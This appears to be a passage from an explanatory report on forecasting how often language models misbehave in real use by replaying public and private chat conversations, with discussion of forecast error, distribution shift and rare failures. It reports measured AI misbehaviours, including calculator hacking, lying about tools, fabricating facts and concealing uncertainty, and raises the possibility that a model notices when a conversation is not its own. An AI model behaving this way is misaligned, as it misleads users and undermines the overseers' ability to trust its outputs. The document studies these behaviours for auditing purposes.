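Another limitation of these measurements is that GPT-5.2 was replayed on its own conversations, so the earlier replies were in its own style. In every real forecast, a new model continues a conversation that another model began, and it might detect that the earlier replies aren't its own. Repeating the measurement with GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's prefixes would show whether it does.

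### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to forecast how often each model would show certain behaviours. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

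An average error of 2.44-fold is surprisingly small for forecasts based on conversations that are two or three years old, but individual forecasts can be much worse. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outside auditor could use these forecasts to tell a common problem from a very rare one, but not to check whether a rate had doubled.

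The replays reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real traffic, even though no model in WildChat showed this behaviour. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new fault if they contain the kind of request that triggers it. They are much less reliable for forecasting when such requests are missing. For six behaviours related to work with tools, such as lying about tools or fabricating facts, errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

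Auditors usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. In tests by Williams and colleagues, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect depends on the behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which is unsurprising because the grader needs to know how certain the model was.

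They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply showed any misalignment. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial audit conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order, even though they used very different conversations. This agreement does not show that either ranking matches behaviour in real use, since OpenAI has no traffic from its competitors' models to check against. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mainly pick up common faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty, and acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The ranking hardly changed with another judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

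### How much real requests shift

The gap between WildChat and recent traffic is one example of how much real requests can shift. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* measures such shifts within WildChat itself, using a framework called LENS. Of its 192 pairs of request sets, 64 differ in time, 56 in user group and 72 in place. The user groups depend on when people first appeared in the data and how many requests they sent per day. The places are nine cities and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

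LENS compares 1,000 opening messages from each set using MAUVE, a measure that is near 1 when two sets of texts are alike and near 0 when they have little in common. It then fine-tunes three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on one set of requests and tests them on the other. GPT-4o picks the better answer between each model's and that of an "oracle", the same model fine-tuned on requests from the population used in the test.

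| What differs | Similarity (MAUVE) | Loses to the oracle (%) | Beats the oracle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random halves) | 0.96 | – | – |
| Time | 0.54 | 44 | 37 |
| User group | 0.61 | 88 | 2 |
| Place | 0.05 | 88 | 1 |

Requests shifted considerably over about a year, and the shift grew with the time between the two sets. Later requests tended to be longer and to contain more detailed instructions. Requests also differed greatly between places, perhaps partly because of a few very active people. Someone who sends hundreds of versions of the same request can dominate a city's sample, and the oracle will then have been trained on near-copies of the test questions. That would also help explain why it almost never loses.

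The similarity score is a poor guide to how much harm a shift does. Requests from different user groups were slightly more alike than requests from different times, yet models lost to the oracle twice as often across user groups as across time. This is partly because, in the comparisons over time, the oracle's training data covers the same early months as its rival's, so the two models learned from much the same requests. A loss means only that the oracle's answer was better, and both answers could have been good. The losses come from small models trained on narrow sets of requests, so they do not indicate how much a shift would harm a large commercial model's answers.

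The similarity scores are more useful for deciding how large a shift to simulate in a stress test. Suppose a company measures its own traffic and finds a similarity of 0.96 between random halves of one month and 0.70 between months a quarter apart. A researcher who simulates a shift by mixing in a growing share of unfamiliar requests can measure the similarity at each share. The share that produces 0.70 matches the shift the company normally sees in a quarter, and the share that produces the company's lowest recorded score provides a more severe test. The scores are comparable only if they all use the same measure and the same number of messages.

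Two shifts with the same score can still differ, since longer requests and requests on new topics might lower it equally. A company that can measure a trait directly should use that measurement instead. In the invented case of models A and B, the ranking flips when fewer than two thirds of users give full details. If the monthly share of the company's users who do so has stayed between 75% and 90% for two years, a flip is a remote possibility, but if it has dipped to 60%, the researcher should test shares above and below two thirds. LENS also covers only opening messages, so the researcher can't use it to set the size of a change in how users respond later in the conversation.

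### Rare failures and new features

Replays can miss a failure because it is rare. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about one chance in ten of appearing in a simulation of a million. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Finding no failures is weak reassurance, since a sample of 200,000 with none is still compatible with a rate of about one in 67,000.

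Finding an unknown behaviour is harder than counting a known one, because the search also has to recognise it. Williams and colleagues looked in GPT-5.4 traffic for new kinds of misalignment that occurred at least about three times per 100,000 replies and found none. Their threshold assumes that the automated search catches anything that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The main evidence for that assumption is that the search would have found calculator hacking in replays of GPT-5.1, but that was a single, fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

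One remedy is to sample risky conversations more heavily, then weight the results to correct for it, as with human grades. Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million conversations overall, but only when a user has asked the model to delete files, which happens in 1% of conversations. Within that 1%, the rate is one in 100,000. If half of a million replays come from such conversations, about five failures should appear, and giving each of those replays a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 restores the correct overall rate. This works only if someone correctly guesses which kinds of conversation produce the failures.

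No weighting of past conversations helps when the relevant ones don't exist yet. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. People's past chats reveal little about what they will ask such an agent to do or how closely they will watch it. Williams and colleagues warn that their results come from a series of similar models and provide little evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. For a new feature, a company has to start with simulated users and deliberately difficult tests, then replay the first real conversations from a limited release before offering the feature to everyone.
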